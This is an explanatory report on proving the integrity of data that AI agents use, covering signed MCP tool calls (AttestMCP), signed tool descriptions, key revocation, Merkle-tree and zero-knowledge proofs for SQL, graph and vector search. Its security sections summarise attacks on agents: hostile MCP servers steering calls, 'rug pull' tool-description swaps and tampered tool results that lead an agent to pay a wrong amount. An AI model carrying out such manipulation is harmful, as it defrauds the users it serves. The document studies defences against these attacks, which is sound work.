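| Model called | Direct call | First call with web proof | 32nd call with web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
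| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The first call took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds longer than a direct one. Later calls took even longer because each request to a chat model repeats the conversation so far, which makes the transcript larger. Database queries don't grow this way, so the first-call figures are probably the better guide for the invoice agent. Large results are a problem because the public notary in these tests accepted at most 16 kilobytes of downloaded data per session, and the researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64.

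Grigor and colleagues also tested a proxy in secure hardware that forwards the request and signs the response. It usually added less than 20% to the time of a direct call, but it handles the data unencrypted. In a demonstration trading agent, they therefore used the proxy for public market prices and used web proofs for calls to the model.

### What AttestMCP protects

AttestMCP is Maloyan and Namiot's proposed security extension for MCP. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes a version that protects each tool call with a keyed tag:

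σ = HMAC(K, session ‖ tool ‖ hash(arguments))

K is a secret session key the software keeps out of the model's context. After checking the tag, the software looks up the call in a permission table, which lists the tools and arguments the session may use. The software fixes this table before the agent reads any untrusted data, so nothing the agent reads later can extend it. The overhead stayed under 0.1 milliseconds per call for arguments up to 4 kilobytes.

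The tag covers only the call, not the result. If someone changes $560 to $440 in the reply, the tag on the original query is still valid. The formula also contains no time or nonce, so two identical payment orders in one session have identical tags, and a separate mechanism has to detect the copy. The earlier design by Maloyan and Namiot includes a time, a nonce and a certificate for the server in each message. It added 8.3 milliseconds per message at first and 2.4 once the software had stored the certificate.

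Maloyan tested the defences on 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old models now. The full set of defences cut the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. This set also includes the permission table, isolated code execution, message-origin labels and barriers between tool servers, so the result doesn't show how much the signatures contributed.

The barriers probably account for a good part of it. Maloyan and Namiot measured them separately, on attacks in which a hostile server tries to influence calls to another server.

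| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The AttestMCP paper describes user approval as the default, but elsewhere it gives these attacks' success rate against AttestMCP as 8.7%, which is the figure for when data flow is blocked. If the overall result of 12.4% also depends on blocking, the defence stopped the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it otherwise could, as well as adding a few milliseconds of delay.

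Maloyan states that the signature confirms where a call came from and that nobody changed it, but not that the user wanted it. When an agent forms a call after reading a malicious response, its software signs that call like any other. If the invoice agent reads $440 instead of $560, it orders a payment of $780 with a valid tag, and the permission table allows it if payments of that size are permitted. A tighter table, such as one listing only known bank accounts, would limit the damage but wouldn't catch the false amount.

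### Signed tool descriptions

Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, and a server can change a tool after the user has approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports that this attack, called a rug pull, succeeded in 80% of ten trials. If the publisher signs the description and the agent's software stores a hash of the approved version, the software will detect any later change to the description. It needs the hash as well as the signature because the publisher can also sign a malicious new version. In the same tests, 90% of trials succeeded for attacks through the data a tool returns, which a signed description does not prevent.

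AttestMCP goes a little further with certificates that list what a server may do. To get one, the operator of a commercial server must prove control of the server's web domain, and the operator of an open-source server must prove control of its account with a package registry, where the maintainer's identity is also checked. The certificate identifies who is behind the tool, but that person or company may still be dishonest.

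*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes each tool request into a structured record called a manifest, checks it against a list of rules, and signs it. The software verifies the signature before running the tool and logs the manifest. In the invoice task, a rule could reject payments to unknown accounts. The signature would then show that the request had passed the rules, but the rules would still use whatever amounts the database had returned, correct or not.

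### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

Someone who steals the database's private key can sign any invoice, and the agent's checks will pass. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that attackers can't extract keys from the special hardware that stores them. Even then, an attacker who takes over the server may get that hardware to sign false data without seeing the key.

Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, everyone who relies on it has to be told. For AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot propose that certificate authorities revoke a stolen key within four hours in an emergency, and that the status information refresh every hour. A thief could therefore use the key for about five hours after the report, plus however long the theft went unnoticed, which is enough time to get a false invoice paid. Sello's owners may keep a copy of the key list for up to 24 hours.

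A thief can write any date into a forged receipt, so Figuera relies on the time the public log recorded it. When a key is revoked, owners reject receipts logged at or after revocation and keep the earlier ones. Forgeries logged between the theft and revocation still pass.

An attacker could also strip the signature from a message and hope that the agent treats the server as an older one that doesn't sign. AttestMCP's software records which servers have signed before and warns if one stops. In AEX, a client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error.

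Revocation doesn't help against a signer who is dishonest from the start. The company can refuse to deal with that signer only after it discovers the dishonesty. It can then use a public-key signature on the false invoice as evidence against the signer, but it couldn't use an HMAC tag this way.

### Ageing algorithms

Signatures also rely on cryptography that may later be broken. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name any algorithm. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed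 up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

AEX and Sello both sign with Ed25519, which isn't one of the post-quantum standards, and the statement doesn't make clear whether Ed25519 is affected. Replacing the signature algorithm is fairly simple for new messages, because both designs include a field that names the algorithm. The agent's software should then stop accepting the old algorithm, or an attacker could keep using it.

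Old receipts need more care, since a company may have to defend a payment years later. If attackers learn to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2030, they could produce a receipt dated 2026. Figuera's rule for stolen keys would help too, because the forgery would be missing from the older part of the log, as long as the log's own cryptography still held. Sello's encryption is a bigger worry, because anyone can copy the encrypted receipts from a public log today, and switching to a new algorithm won't protect those copies if the encryption fails later.

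## Can a database prove that it answered a query correctly?

A database can prove that its answer is the exact output of a query if someone has fixed the data in advance with a cryptographic commitment. For a simple search of a sorted table, the proof consists of a few hashes and neighbouring rows. For more general SQL queries, a system published in 2026 takes about a minute to prove an answer over a million rows. An agent can still make a wrong payment if the committed data is false or out of date, or if its query doesn't match what the user asked.

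### Why signing each answer isn't enough

A correctly signed reply can still leave out an invoice that matches the query, because of a faulty index, a search that stopped early or an intruder. If the database signs only a total, the agent can't check the addition either.

A server that signs every answer also has to keep its private key where an intruder could reach it, as Devanbu, Gertz and colleagues point out in *Authentic Data Publication over the Internet*. Sending every client the whole database is impractical, and so is signing the answers to all possible queries in advance. The researchers instead have the data's owner compute a short digest of the whole table after each update and sign it on a machine that can stay offline. A separate publisher, which holds no signing key, answers the queries. Clients don't have to trust the publisher because it must show that each answer is consistent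 with the signed digest. In the invoice task, the owner could be the company's finance department and the publisher a cloud provider.

### A Merkle tree over four invoices

The digest is the top of a Merkle tree. The finance department sorts the invoices by amount and hashes each row. It then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

```
              root = h(H12 ‖ H34)
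              /                 \
     H12 = h(H1 ‖ H2)     H34 = h(H3 ‖ H4)
       /        \            /        \
      H1        H2          H3        H4
     $120      $340        $560      $950
```

The department signs the root and sends it to the agent's software. To prove that the $340 invoice is in the table, the provider sends that row, H1 and H34. The software hashes the row to get H2, combines it with H1 to get H12, combines that with H34, and compares the result with the signed root. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, so a proof for a table of a million rows needs only about 20 hashes.

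If someone changes the $560 invoice to $440, H3, H34 and the root change, while H1, H2 and H12 stay the same. The provider can't restore the original root by adjusting another value, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The check therefore catches changes to the reply and changes made to the stored table after the department signed the root.

So far, the provider could still send the $560 invoice with a perfectly good proof and leave out the $340 one. To rule this out, Devanbu and colleagues also require the rows on either side of the answer. For the range from $300 to $600, the provider returns $340 and $560 along with their neighbours, $120 and $950. The software then checks that:

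1. $120 lies below the range and $950 above it;
2. the four rows hash to the signed root;
3. the rows occupy consecutive positions in the tree.

The table is sorted by amount, so any other invoice between $300 and $600 would have to sit between $120 and $950, and the software has checked every row there. To hide the $340 invoice, a provider would have to present $120 and $560 as neighbours, but they are in positions 1 and 3. The provider could supply H2 without the row itself, which would produce the right root, but the software would detect an unopened position in the middle of the range and reject the answer.

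The same method can prove that nothing matches. If the agent asks for invoices between $600 and $900, the provider shows that $560 and $950 are next to each other in the sorted table. Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, have the owner add an artificial row at each end of the table to handle ranges that run past it. The owner can order invoices with the same amount by invoice number.

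All of this relies on whoever builds the tree sorting the invoices honestly. If the cloud provider built the tree itself, it could arrange the invoices as $120, $560, $950, $340. It could then return $560 with the neighbours $120 and $950, and the agent's software would accept the answer as complete.

Neighbouring rows can also reveal data the client has no right to see. The owner can limit this by hashing each column separately before hashing the row, so that the provider reveals only the neighbour's amount and sends hashes for the rest. But sometimes the amount itself is confidential. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a personnel officer may see only salaries below $9,000, but the neighbouring row that proves the list complete shows a salary of $12,100. Their scheme proves that the next salary is outside the permitted range without disclosing it.

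### Queries that trees handle badly

Researchers call Merkle trees and similar constructions authenticated data structures. They are fast because the owner does most of the computation in advance, but this also limits the queries they can support. A tree sorted by amount can't be used to efficiently prove the result of a search by due date, so the owner needs a second tree for that. Queries that combine both conditions are harder. If 5,000 invoices fall between $300 and $600 and only three of them are due today, a proof based on two separate trees may have to account for all 5,000.

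Devanbu and colleagues solve this case by attaching a tree sorted by date to every node of the tree sorted by amount. This keeps the proof short, but with a million invoices the structure takes roughly 20 times as much space, and each further column multiplies that again. For joins, which combine rows from two tables, the owner has to build a tree over the combined table in advance. The researchers considered this acceptable because ordinary applications send a fixed set of queries in which only the values change. An agent often writes a new query for each task, so the owner may not have built the right tree.

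The survey by Zhang and colleagues also covers a check that takes less computation and needs no proofs. The owner plants fake records that the provider can't tell from real ones, and rejects any answer that omits a fake record matching the query. If ten fake invoices match and the provider skips a random half of the table, the chance that all ten still appear is about 1 in 1,000. The check works well against a provider that skips records to save work, but badly against a supplier who bribes the provider to hide the $340 invoice, because the supplier knows that this invoice is real.

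### Turning a query into equations

More general proof systems can also prove a total without revealing the rows behind it. For example, they can prove that the invoices between $300 and $600 add up to $900, which is the correct answer to the query `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices WHERE amount BETWEEN 300 AND 600`.

The table's owner first encodes each column as a polynomial whose values at fixed points are the column's entries, and publishes a short commitment c to these polynomials. The database operator, who acts as the prover, then expresses the query as equations that the data must satisfy.

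The filter needs some care because these systems calculate with a finite set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so "less than" has no direct meaning. Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024), in *PoneglyphDB*, handle comparisons with a flag. To test whether an amount x is below a threshold t, the prover sets the flag f to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and proves that

0 ≤ (x − t) + f·u < u

where u is an upper bound on the amounts. Take u = 1,000 and t = 300. For the $340 invoice, f = 0 gives 40, which is within bounds, while f = 1 gives 1,040, which isn't. The prover therefore can't pretend that this invoice is below $300 and drop it from the total. A second flag, g, tests in the same way whether the amount is below $601, assuming whole dollars. An invoice counts if it is not below $300 but is below $601, so k = (1 − f)·g. A running total s then adds up the invoices that count:

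| Amount x | Below 300? (f) | Below 601? (g) | Counts? (k) | Running total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 340 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 340 |
| 560 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| 950 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In each row, the new total must equal the previous total plus k·x, and the last total must equal the answer. Wrong arithmetic or a missing invoice breaks one of these equations.

Proving that a result is correct is often more efficient than proving every step that produced it. To sort a table, for example, *ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lets the database order the rows in the usual way, then proves only that the sorted table contains exactly the same rows as the original and that each row is in the right order relative to the next. It handles joins similarly. On one test query with several joins and sums, this approach was 410 times faster than proving every step of the computation.

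The agent would need a join to get each invoice with the supplier's bank account from another table. In PoneglyphDB, the prover divides the invoices into those with a matching account and those without. It proves that the two groups make up the whole invoice table, that the supplier numbers agree in every joined row, and that no invoice in the unmatched group has a supplier number that appears in the accounts table. The last check stops the prover from omitting an invoice by falsely claiming that its supplier has no account.

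To produce the proof, the prover also commits to the flags, totals and other intermediate columns, and combines all the equations into statements about polynomials. The verifier, here the agent's software, tests these statements at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at only a limited number of points, and PoneglyphDB picks the point from numbers up to about 254 bits long, so a false statement has almost no chance of passing. The verifier can choose the point while exchanging messages with the prover, or both sides can calculate it from a hash of the commitments. Using the hash lets the prover send a finished proof that anyone can check later.

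### What the proof guarantees

The software accepts a statement of this form:

There is a database D such that Commit(D) = c and Q(D) = R.

In words, result R is the output of query Q on the database committed to by c. The software has c, Q and R, but doesn't need to see D. A commitment binds its maker to one database, so the prover can't commit to one table and answer from another. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness to mean that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a result that doesn't follow from the query on the committed data.

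The guarantee covers both integrity and completeness, because an answer with a changed or missing row does not equal Q(D). It covers authenticity only if the software obtained c from the right party, for example with the finance department's signature on it. The software must also check the proof against the query the agent sent. If it accepted a query description supplied with the proof, the provider could prove the answer to an easier question.

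Query answers can reveal information about hidden rows. If the agent asks for the total of invoices between $300 and $600, then between $300 and $500, and gets $900 and $340, it can work out that the invoices above $500 and up to $600 total $560. Gu and colleagues leave it to the database owner to refuse such queries or add random noise to the answers. ZKSQL also discloses the structure of each table and the number of rows.

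### How long a proof takes

Most researchers measure these systems on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of 22 business queries on a made-up database of parts, suppliers, customers and orders. *IntegriDB*, an early system from 2015, supported 12 of the queries. It took about seven hours to prepare a database whose largest table had six million rows, and another hour and 45 minutes to prove one answer.

ZKSQL was the first system to offer zero-knowledge proofs for ad hoc SQL queries. Its proofs took minutes on six TPC-H queries with 60,000 rows in the largest table, and proving one of these queries took about three times as long each time the table doubled in size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proving a query is several orders of magnitude slower than running it without a proof. ZKSQL also requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages throughout, and the result convinces only the verifier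 that took part. PoneglyphDB produces a self-contained proof at similar or better speed, so an auditor could later check the proof that the invoice agent relied on.

*TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results for a broad range of SQL. Its system handles 17 of the 22 queries and proves answers 6.3 to 63 times faster than earlier systems. Part of the gain comes from its query planner, which looks for the sequence of steps that is fastest to prove, rather than the fastest to run as an ordinary database would.

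| System | Test | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegriDB | One query, 6 million rows | 6,422 s | 232 ms | 184 kB |
| PoneglyphDB | Three queries, 60,000 rows | 161–313 s | 617–739 ms | 9–30 kB |
| TruthTable | TPC-H queries, a million rows | 55 s on average | 32 ms on average | 24 kB on average |

The systems ran on different machines and different sets of queries, so the table gives only a rough comparison. In all of them the prover does nearly all the computation, and the agent's software can check the proof in under a second. Proving time generally grows with the size of the database table. PoneglyphDB took 180 seconds for one query on 60,000 rows and 683 seconds on 240,000. Even small tables take time, because the first step alone took more than 50 seconds before the system started on the query. Running the database in secure hardware avoids most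 of this delay, but the company then has to trust the hardware.

A one-minute delay is tolerable before a payment, but not when an agent sends hundreds of queries while a user waits. *Spitz* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a design for a verifiable database, distinguishes between checking a result before anything depends on it and checking many results later in one batch. Batch checking handles more queries, but checking first is better when a mistake would be hard to undo. The invoice agent could do both, using unproven answers to prepare the payment and waiting for the proof before it sends the money.

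*qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography built specifically for databases instead of a general proof system, and the size of its proofs doesn't depend on the size of the database. It has less than a tenth as much code as comparable systems based on general proofs, which matters for both maintenance and security, since a programming error in the verifier could lead it to accept a false proof. The paper also describes a version designed to withstand quantum computers.

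### Sub-second proofs for simpler queries

The company Space and Time reports much shorter times for its own product. According to its page *Proof of SQL*, the software can prove analytic queries over more than a million rows in less than a second on graphics processors. Another of its pages, *ZK-Proven SQL Queries*, gives a more cautious figure of under three seconds for million-row tables.

The company benchmarked four queries on randomly generated tables: a filter with one condition, a filter with four conditions, a grouped sum and count, and a join of two tables on one column. These are much simpler than many TPC-H queries, which may combine several joins, filters and sums, so the figures don't show that Proof of SQL is faster than TruthTable on the same work. According to the documentation, broader support for joins and nested queries is still future work, and security audits are under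 way.

The invoice query needs only comparisons and a sum, both of which Proof of SQL supports. In the company's introductory example, which uses a table of four rows, the software took 0.47 seconds to produce a proof and 7 milliseconds to check it, after half a second to warm up the graphics processor. If proofs are as fast in ordinary use, an agent could get them for simple queries with a delay its users would barely notice.

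### Graph databases

Before it pays a new supplier, the agent might ask whether any chain of owners connects that supplier to a company on a blocklist. Graph databases store such links directly and search them step by step. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* that these searches are awkward to prove correct. The equations in a proof must have a fixed structure, but the path of a graph search depends on what it finds. Their system, ZKGraph, breaks the search into standard steps, such as moving from a set of companies to all their direct owners, and checks the result of each step.

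VerfGraph keeps this approach but needs far fewer comparisons, which are among the operations that take the most computation to prove. On complex queries about a simulated social network, Ma and colleagues measured proving times 33.9 to 59.7 times shorter than ZKGraph's. The proofs were smaller than a megabyte and took milliseconds to check. VerfGraph can also prove counts and shortest paths across links with different weights. Unlike ZKGraph, it doesn't need a one-time setup ceremony, which produces secret values that would let anyone who kept them forge proofs. It relies on hash functions, which researchers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

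### False data before the commitment

Suppose an intruder replaces the supplier's bank account with their own on Monday afternoon, and the finance department publishes its commitment that night. When the agent asks for the supplier's account on Tuesday, the database returns the intruder's account with a valid proof, because the committed table contains it. The proof may even make the agent more confident in the false account.

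Gu and colleagues propose an auditor whom both sides trust. The auditor reads the raw database, confirms that it is genuine, and checks that the published commitment matches it. For the invoice agent, this could mean comparing account numbers with letters from the suppliers' banks. The audit covers only the version the auditor saw, so someone also has to examine later changes.

### Old and conflicting commitments

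Now suppose the $560 invoice arrives on Tuesday. The provider answers Wednesday's query from Monday's table, in which $340 is the only invoice between $300 and $600. It sends Monday's commitment with the department's genuine signature and a correct proof. The total is within the contract limit, so the agent pays.

To prevent this, the department can sign a date and version number along with each commitment, and the agent's software can reject all but the latest version. The software needs a reliable way to find out which version is the latest, because a provider that controls its only source of commitments could withhold the new one. An expiry date on each commitment limits how long the provider could keep using an old version.

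Even an accurate nightly commitment omits data that arrived after it was made, which is a reason to publish commitments more often. PoneglyphDB took 2.9 seconds to commit to the benchmark database with 60,000 rows in its main table and 10.9 seconds with 240,000. A Merkle tree takes less computation to update, since changing one row affects only the hashes on the path above it. The payment system should also check the version again just before it sends the money, in case a new invoice arrived while the agent was working.

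A dishonest owner, or a thief with the owner's key, can also maintain two tables. The auditor receives a commitment to the table with the $560 invoice, and the agent receives a commitment to a copy that lists that invoice as $440. Each gets valid proofs for its own version. The agent adds $340 and $440, gets $780 and pays, while the auditor finds nothing wrong.

The agent's software and the auditor can discover this by comparing their commitments, which are short and easy to exchange. Two different commitments with the same version number and the owner's signature are evidence of cheating. Gu and colleagues suggest publishing each commitment on a blockchain such as Ethereum, where everyone sees the same entry and nobody can replace it unnoticed. This helps only if the agent's software reads the commitment directly from the blockchain instead of accepting a copy from the provider.

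Proof of SQL passes new data through the verifier before it reaches the database, and the verifier calculates and keeps the commitment. The database operator therefore can't choose an old commitment or show different ones to different clients, provided that all clients use the same verifier. False data that enters through the verifier still ends up in the commitment.

### A correct answer to the wrong query

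The user asked for all invoices between $300 and $600. Suppose the agent's model adds a condition and searches only for approved invoices. The $340 invoice is still awaiting approval, so the query returns $560, which is within the limit. The proof is valid and the table is current, but the query doesn't match the user's request.

Models make this kind of mistake regularly. In tests of *SEMA-SQL* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries, the system misunderstood the question or wrote the query incorrectly in 5% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. Typical mistakes were counting the wrong things and leaving out a filter. Of the 288 queries with errors of meaning classified in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), 129 had wrong filters, 44 had wrong joins and 31 had wrong sums or other aggregates. A wrong filter is hard to spot from the result, because the output still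 looks like an ordinary list of invoices or a plausible total.

Human review offers only limited protection against wrong queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined two collections of questions with human-written SQL reference answers, used to test AI systems. It found a wrong query, a wrong explanatory note or an ambiguous question in 52.8% of the examples in one collection and 62.8% in the other. One query, for a question about pupils in grades 1 to 12, used a column that also included kindergarten, and another swapped latitude and longitude. A proof system would have certified the results of both queries as correct.

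These errors also make it hard to measure how often models get queries wrong. The researchers corrected every error they found in a random sample of 100 examples from one widely used test set. One system's measured accuracy on the sample then rose from 62% to 81%, and the system moved from seventh place to first among the 16 tested.

As a partial remedy, the same study presents an AI reviewer that tests a query step by step, running small queries of its own to see what the columns contain. Human experts agreed that there was an error in 83% of the examples it flagged in one collection and 89% in the other. A similar reviewer could check the invoice agent's query before the database spends a minute proving the answer, but it would need trustworthy data for its own tests.

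For a routine task such as paying invoices, the company can avoid most of this risk by not letting the model write SQL. The finance department can write and test one query, and the model fills in only the supplier and the two amounts. The agent's software can compare those three values with the user's request before it sends the query. A fixed query also suits the proof systems because the owner can prepare the right Merkle tree or set of equations in advance.

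## Can a search system prove that it returned the right documents?

A search system can prove that it ran a published search method correctly on a collection fixed by a cryptographic commitment. Atlas, a system from September 2026, does this in 0.8 seconds for a million image vectors, but can take 13 seconds for a text search. The proof does not show that the documents are the right ones for the task. If the system searched an old copy of the collection, the proof could be valid and the invoice agent would still receive the contract with the $1,000 limit.

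### Search by meaning

The invoice agent needs the clause that limits payments to a supplier, but the contract may word it quite differently from the agent's question. Many search systems therefore compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model, which is a type of neural network, turns each document into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that lie close together. The system turns the question into a vector too and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest. A common measure of distance between a question q and a document x is

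d(q, x) = (q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (q_D − x_D)²

where D is the number of entries in each vector, often several hundred or more. Suppose there were only two entries and the agent's question had the vector (5, 5):

| Document | Vector | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded contract, $1,000 limit | (6, 6) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Current contract, $800 limit | (6, 7) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Guide to submitting invoices | (1, 9) | 16 + 16 = 32 |

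The search ranks the superseded contract first even though it calculates the distances correctly. Two versions of a contract share most of their wording, and the distance doesn't depend on which one is in force. An agent that reads the top two results would at least see both versions and could compare their dates.

An exact search of a million vectors with 128 entries each calculates 128 million squared differences for every question. Proving all of them would be impractical, according to *V3DB*, so the published systems prove approximate searches, which check only a promising part of the collection and sometimes miss the nearest vector. Researchers measure this loss of accuracy with recall@1, the share of questions for which the top result is the nearest vector.

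### Why a search is hard to prove

A cluster-based index sorts the vectors into groups in advance and records the centre of each group. The search compares the question with all the centres, then scans the few groups with the closest centres. If the nearest vector lies just across the border in a group that the search doesn't scan, the search misses it.

Graph-based indexes avoid this problem by linking each document to others with nearby vectors. The most widely used kind is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). An HNSW search starts from a fixed document in the sparse top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked document closest to the question. A few long jumps through the upper layers cover most of the distance, and the search ends in a bottom layer that contains every document. There it keeps a list of the closest documents found so far and follows the links of the nearest one it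 hasn't yet explored. It stops when that document is further from the question than everything on the list. Because the search can change direction at every step, it usually finds better results than a cluster search.

The same flexibility makes it hard to prove. As with the graph databases in the previous section, the equations in the proof have to be ready before anyone knows which path the search will take. Even a single choice adds work. To choose between two values x₀ and x₁, the prover uses a number b and two equations:

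b(b − 1) = 0

y = (1 − b)·x₀ + b·x₁

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second sets y to the chosen value. An ordinary program would calculate only the chosen value, but the proof has to cover both. HNSW makes choices like this for every neighbour it examines, and some questions take many more steps than others. A direct translation into equations would have to cover every branch at every step of the longest possible search. Several designs use clusters instead because a cluster search can follow the same sequence of steps for every question.

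### V3DB and proofs on demand

*V3DB* describes a cluster-based system that works in four stages:

1. The operator gives every cluster the same number of slots. Vectors that don't fit move to the nearest cluster with room, and a flag on each empty slot keeps it out of the results.
2. The operator publishes a commitment to this snapshot of the collection, using a Merkle tree over the cluster centres and slots. After an update, the operator repeats both stages.
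3. For each question, the system finds the nearest centres, scores every slot in their clusters and returns the top results without a proof.
4. If the client challenges an answer, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published method gives exactly those results on the committed snapshot.

Like ZKSQL, V3DB sorts the results outside the proof and proves only that the sorted list is correct. If the distances are 7, 2 and 5, the operator supplies the list 2, 5, 7, and the proof checks that

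(α − 7)(α − 2)(α − 5) = (α − 2)(α − 5)(α − 7)

for a random number α that the operator can't choose. If the operator had changed the 2 to a 3, the two sides would be equal only if α happened to be 5 or 7, and α comes from an enormous range. The proof then needs to check only that the returned results are in order and that no other candidate is closer than the last of them. Together with a similar shortcut for table lookups, this cut the proving time in the largest test from 527 seconds to 24.

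| Test | Slots | Entries per vector | Time to prove | Peak memory | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8,192 | 128 | 0.79 s | 11 GiB | 8 ms |
| Large | 65,536 | 256 | 24 s | 447 GiB | 11 ms |

These tests ran on a server with 256 processor cores and a terabyte of memory, and even the "large" index is small for a search system. On SIFT1M, a standard collection of a million image vectors with 128 entries each, a proof took between about 6 and 29 seconds, depending mainly on the number of clusters. The time rises in jumps because the prover pads the equations to the next power of two. Increasing the clusters from 4,096 to 8,192 raised the proof time from 14 seconds to 29.

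The system also loses a lot of accuracy. To save work, it compresses each vector into eight one-byte codes, so it ranks documents by approximate distances. On SIFT1M, recall@1 was 50% in the most accurate setting and 45% in the one chosen for fast proofs. Ordinary search software with the same compression scored almost the same, so the loss comes from the compression and the clusters, not from the fixed number of slots. The nearest vector was in the top 100 results for 96% of queries in the most accurate setting and 87% in the faster one, but that is little help to an agent that reads only the first few results.

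Proving only challenged answers saves most of the computation when disputes are rare, but the invoice agent should still issue its challenge before it pays. V3DB does not prevent the operator from refusing to produce a proof, so the agent's software has to treat a missing proof like a failed one.

### How Atlas proves a graph search

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, made HNSW searches practical to prove by changing three things.

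Each vector and link that the search uses has to match the commitment. A simple check would process the whole index for every question, even though the search visits only a tiny part of it. Atlas does much of the work when the operator builds the index. It prepares the committed tables once, and after that the work for each question depends on the length of the search path rather than the size of the collection.

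Atlas also rearranges the search into a fixed shape. It treats the drop from one layer to the next as another link, so the separate searches of the upper layers become one. In the bottom layer, HNSW normally keeps one list of the best results and another of documents to explore, and updates both after each neighbour. Atlas keeps a single list, marks the documents it has explored, and adds all the neighbours at once.

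Suppose the list has room for two documents and holds ones at distances 5 and 8, and the new neighbours are at 3, 7 and 9. If the ordinary search looks at 3 first, it replaces 8 with 3 and then rejects 7. If it looks at 7 first, it replaces 8 with 7, then 7 with 3. Either way it ends with 3 and 5, as it would by putting all five together and keeping the nearest two. Avramov and colleagues prove that the rearranged search returns the same result as HNSW if it has enough steps. The number of steps must be fixed, so a search that needs more ends early and returns the best candidates so far. With a limit high enough for 95% of searches, recall@1 stayed within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary HNSW on the SIFT1M vectors and larger collections of the same kind.

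Finally, Atlas combines the checks for all the steps into one. It labels each entry with its step number, so that an entry from step 4 can match only others from step 4. HNSW skips documents it has already seen, so a dishonest operator could hide the current contract by marking it as seen when it first came up. Atlas therefore uses the labels to check that every document marked as seen appeared at an earlier step. It also checks that no document counts as new more than once.

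| Collection | Entries per vector | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million image vectors (SIFT1M) | 128 | 0.80 s | 40 ms | 16.5 kB |
| 10 million image vectors | 128 | 1.22 s | 50 ms | 16.5 kB |
| 100 million image vectors | 128 | 1.98 s | 70 ms | 16.5 kB |
| 1 million image vectors (GIST1M) | 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s | 75.5 kB |

Recall@1 was above 90% in all these tests, which ran on a 96-core processor. A collection a hundred times larger took only two and a half times as long, but longer vectors increased the time substantially. GIST1M also needed a wider search to reach the same recall, which accounts for part of its 37 seconds.

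The tests on text are a better guide for the invoice agent. In a complete question-answering system with an ordinary text embedding model, a proof took 13.3 seconds in the most accurate setting. Compressing the vectors to 128 entries reduced this to 4.3 seconds, but lowered the answers' F1 score by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

### How other systems compare

*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published five months earlier, presented the first proof system designed for HNSW. On a million vectors with 128 entries each, it took 50 seconds to prove a typical search on one processor thread. In a comparison with matching search settings and similar processors, again on one thread, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. An Atlas proof reveals only the result, while a zkRAG proof also reveals how many steps the search took in each layer.

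*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses clusters. The paper reports that it took 96 seconds to prove a search of a 37-gigabyte dataset and 3 seconds to verify the proof. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, answers based on a faster but less accurate setting of Atlas had an F1 of 60.3, and the proof took 2.5 seconds. VeriRAG's answers had an F1 of 46.9, and its proof took 6.6 seconds. Avramov and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, using their rivals' published figures and similar hardware.

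The Atlas paper doesn't compare Atlas with VERIF, a stronger cluster-based system that appeared a month earlier. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the full vectors in the chosen clusters, which avoids the losses from compression, but the search can still miss a document in another cluster. VERIF took 5.9 seconds to prove a search of 32 million SIFT vectors and 11.6 seconds for 8 million vectors with 768 entries each. The 11.6 seconds is in the same range as Atlas's times on text, so clusters may still be competitive for document search.

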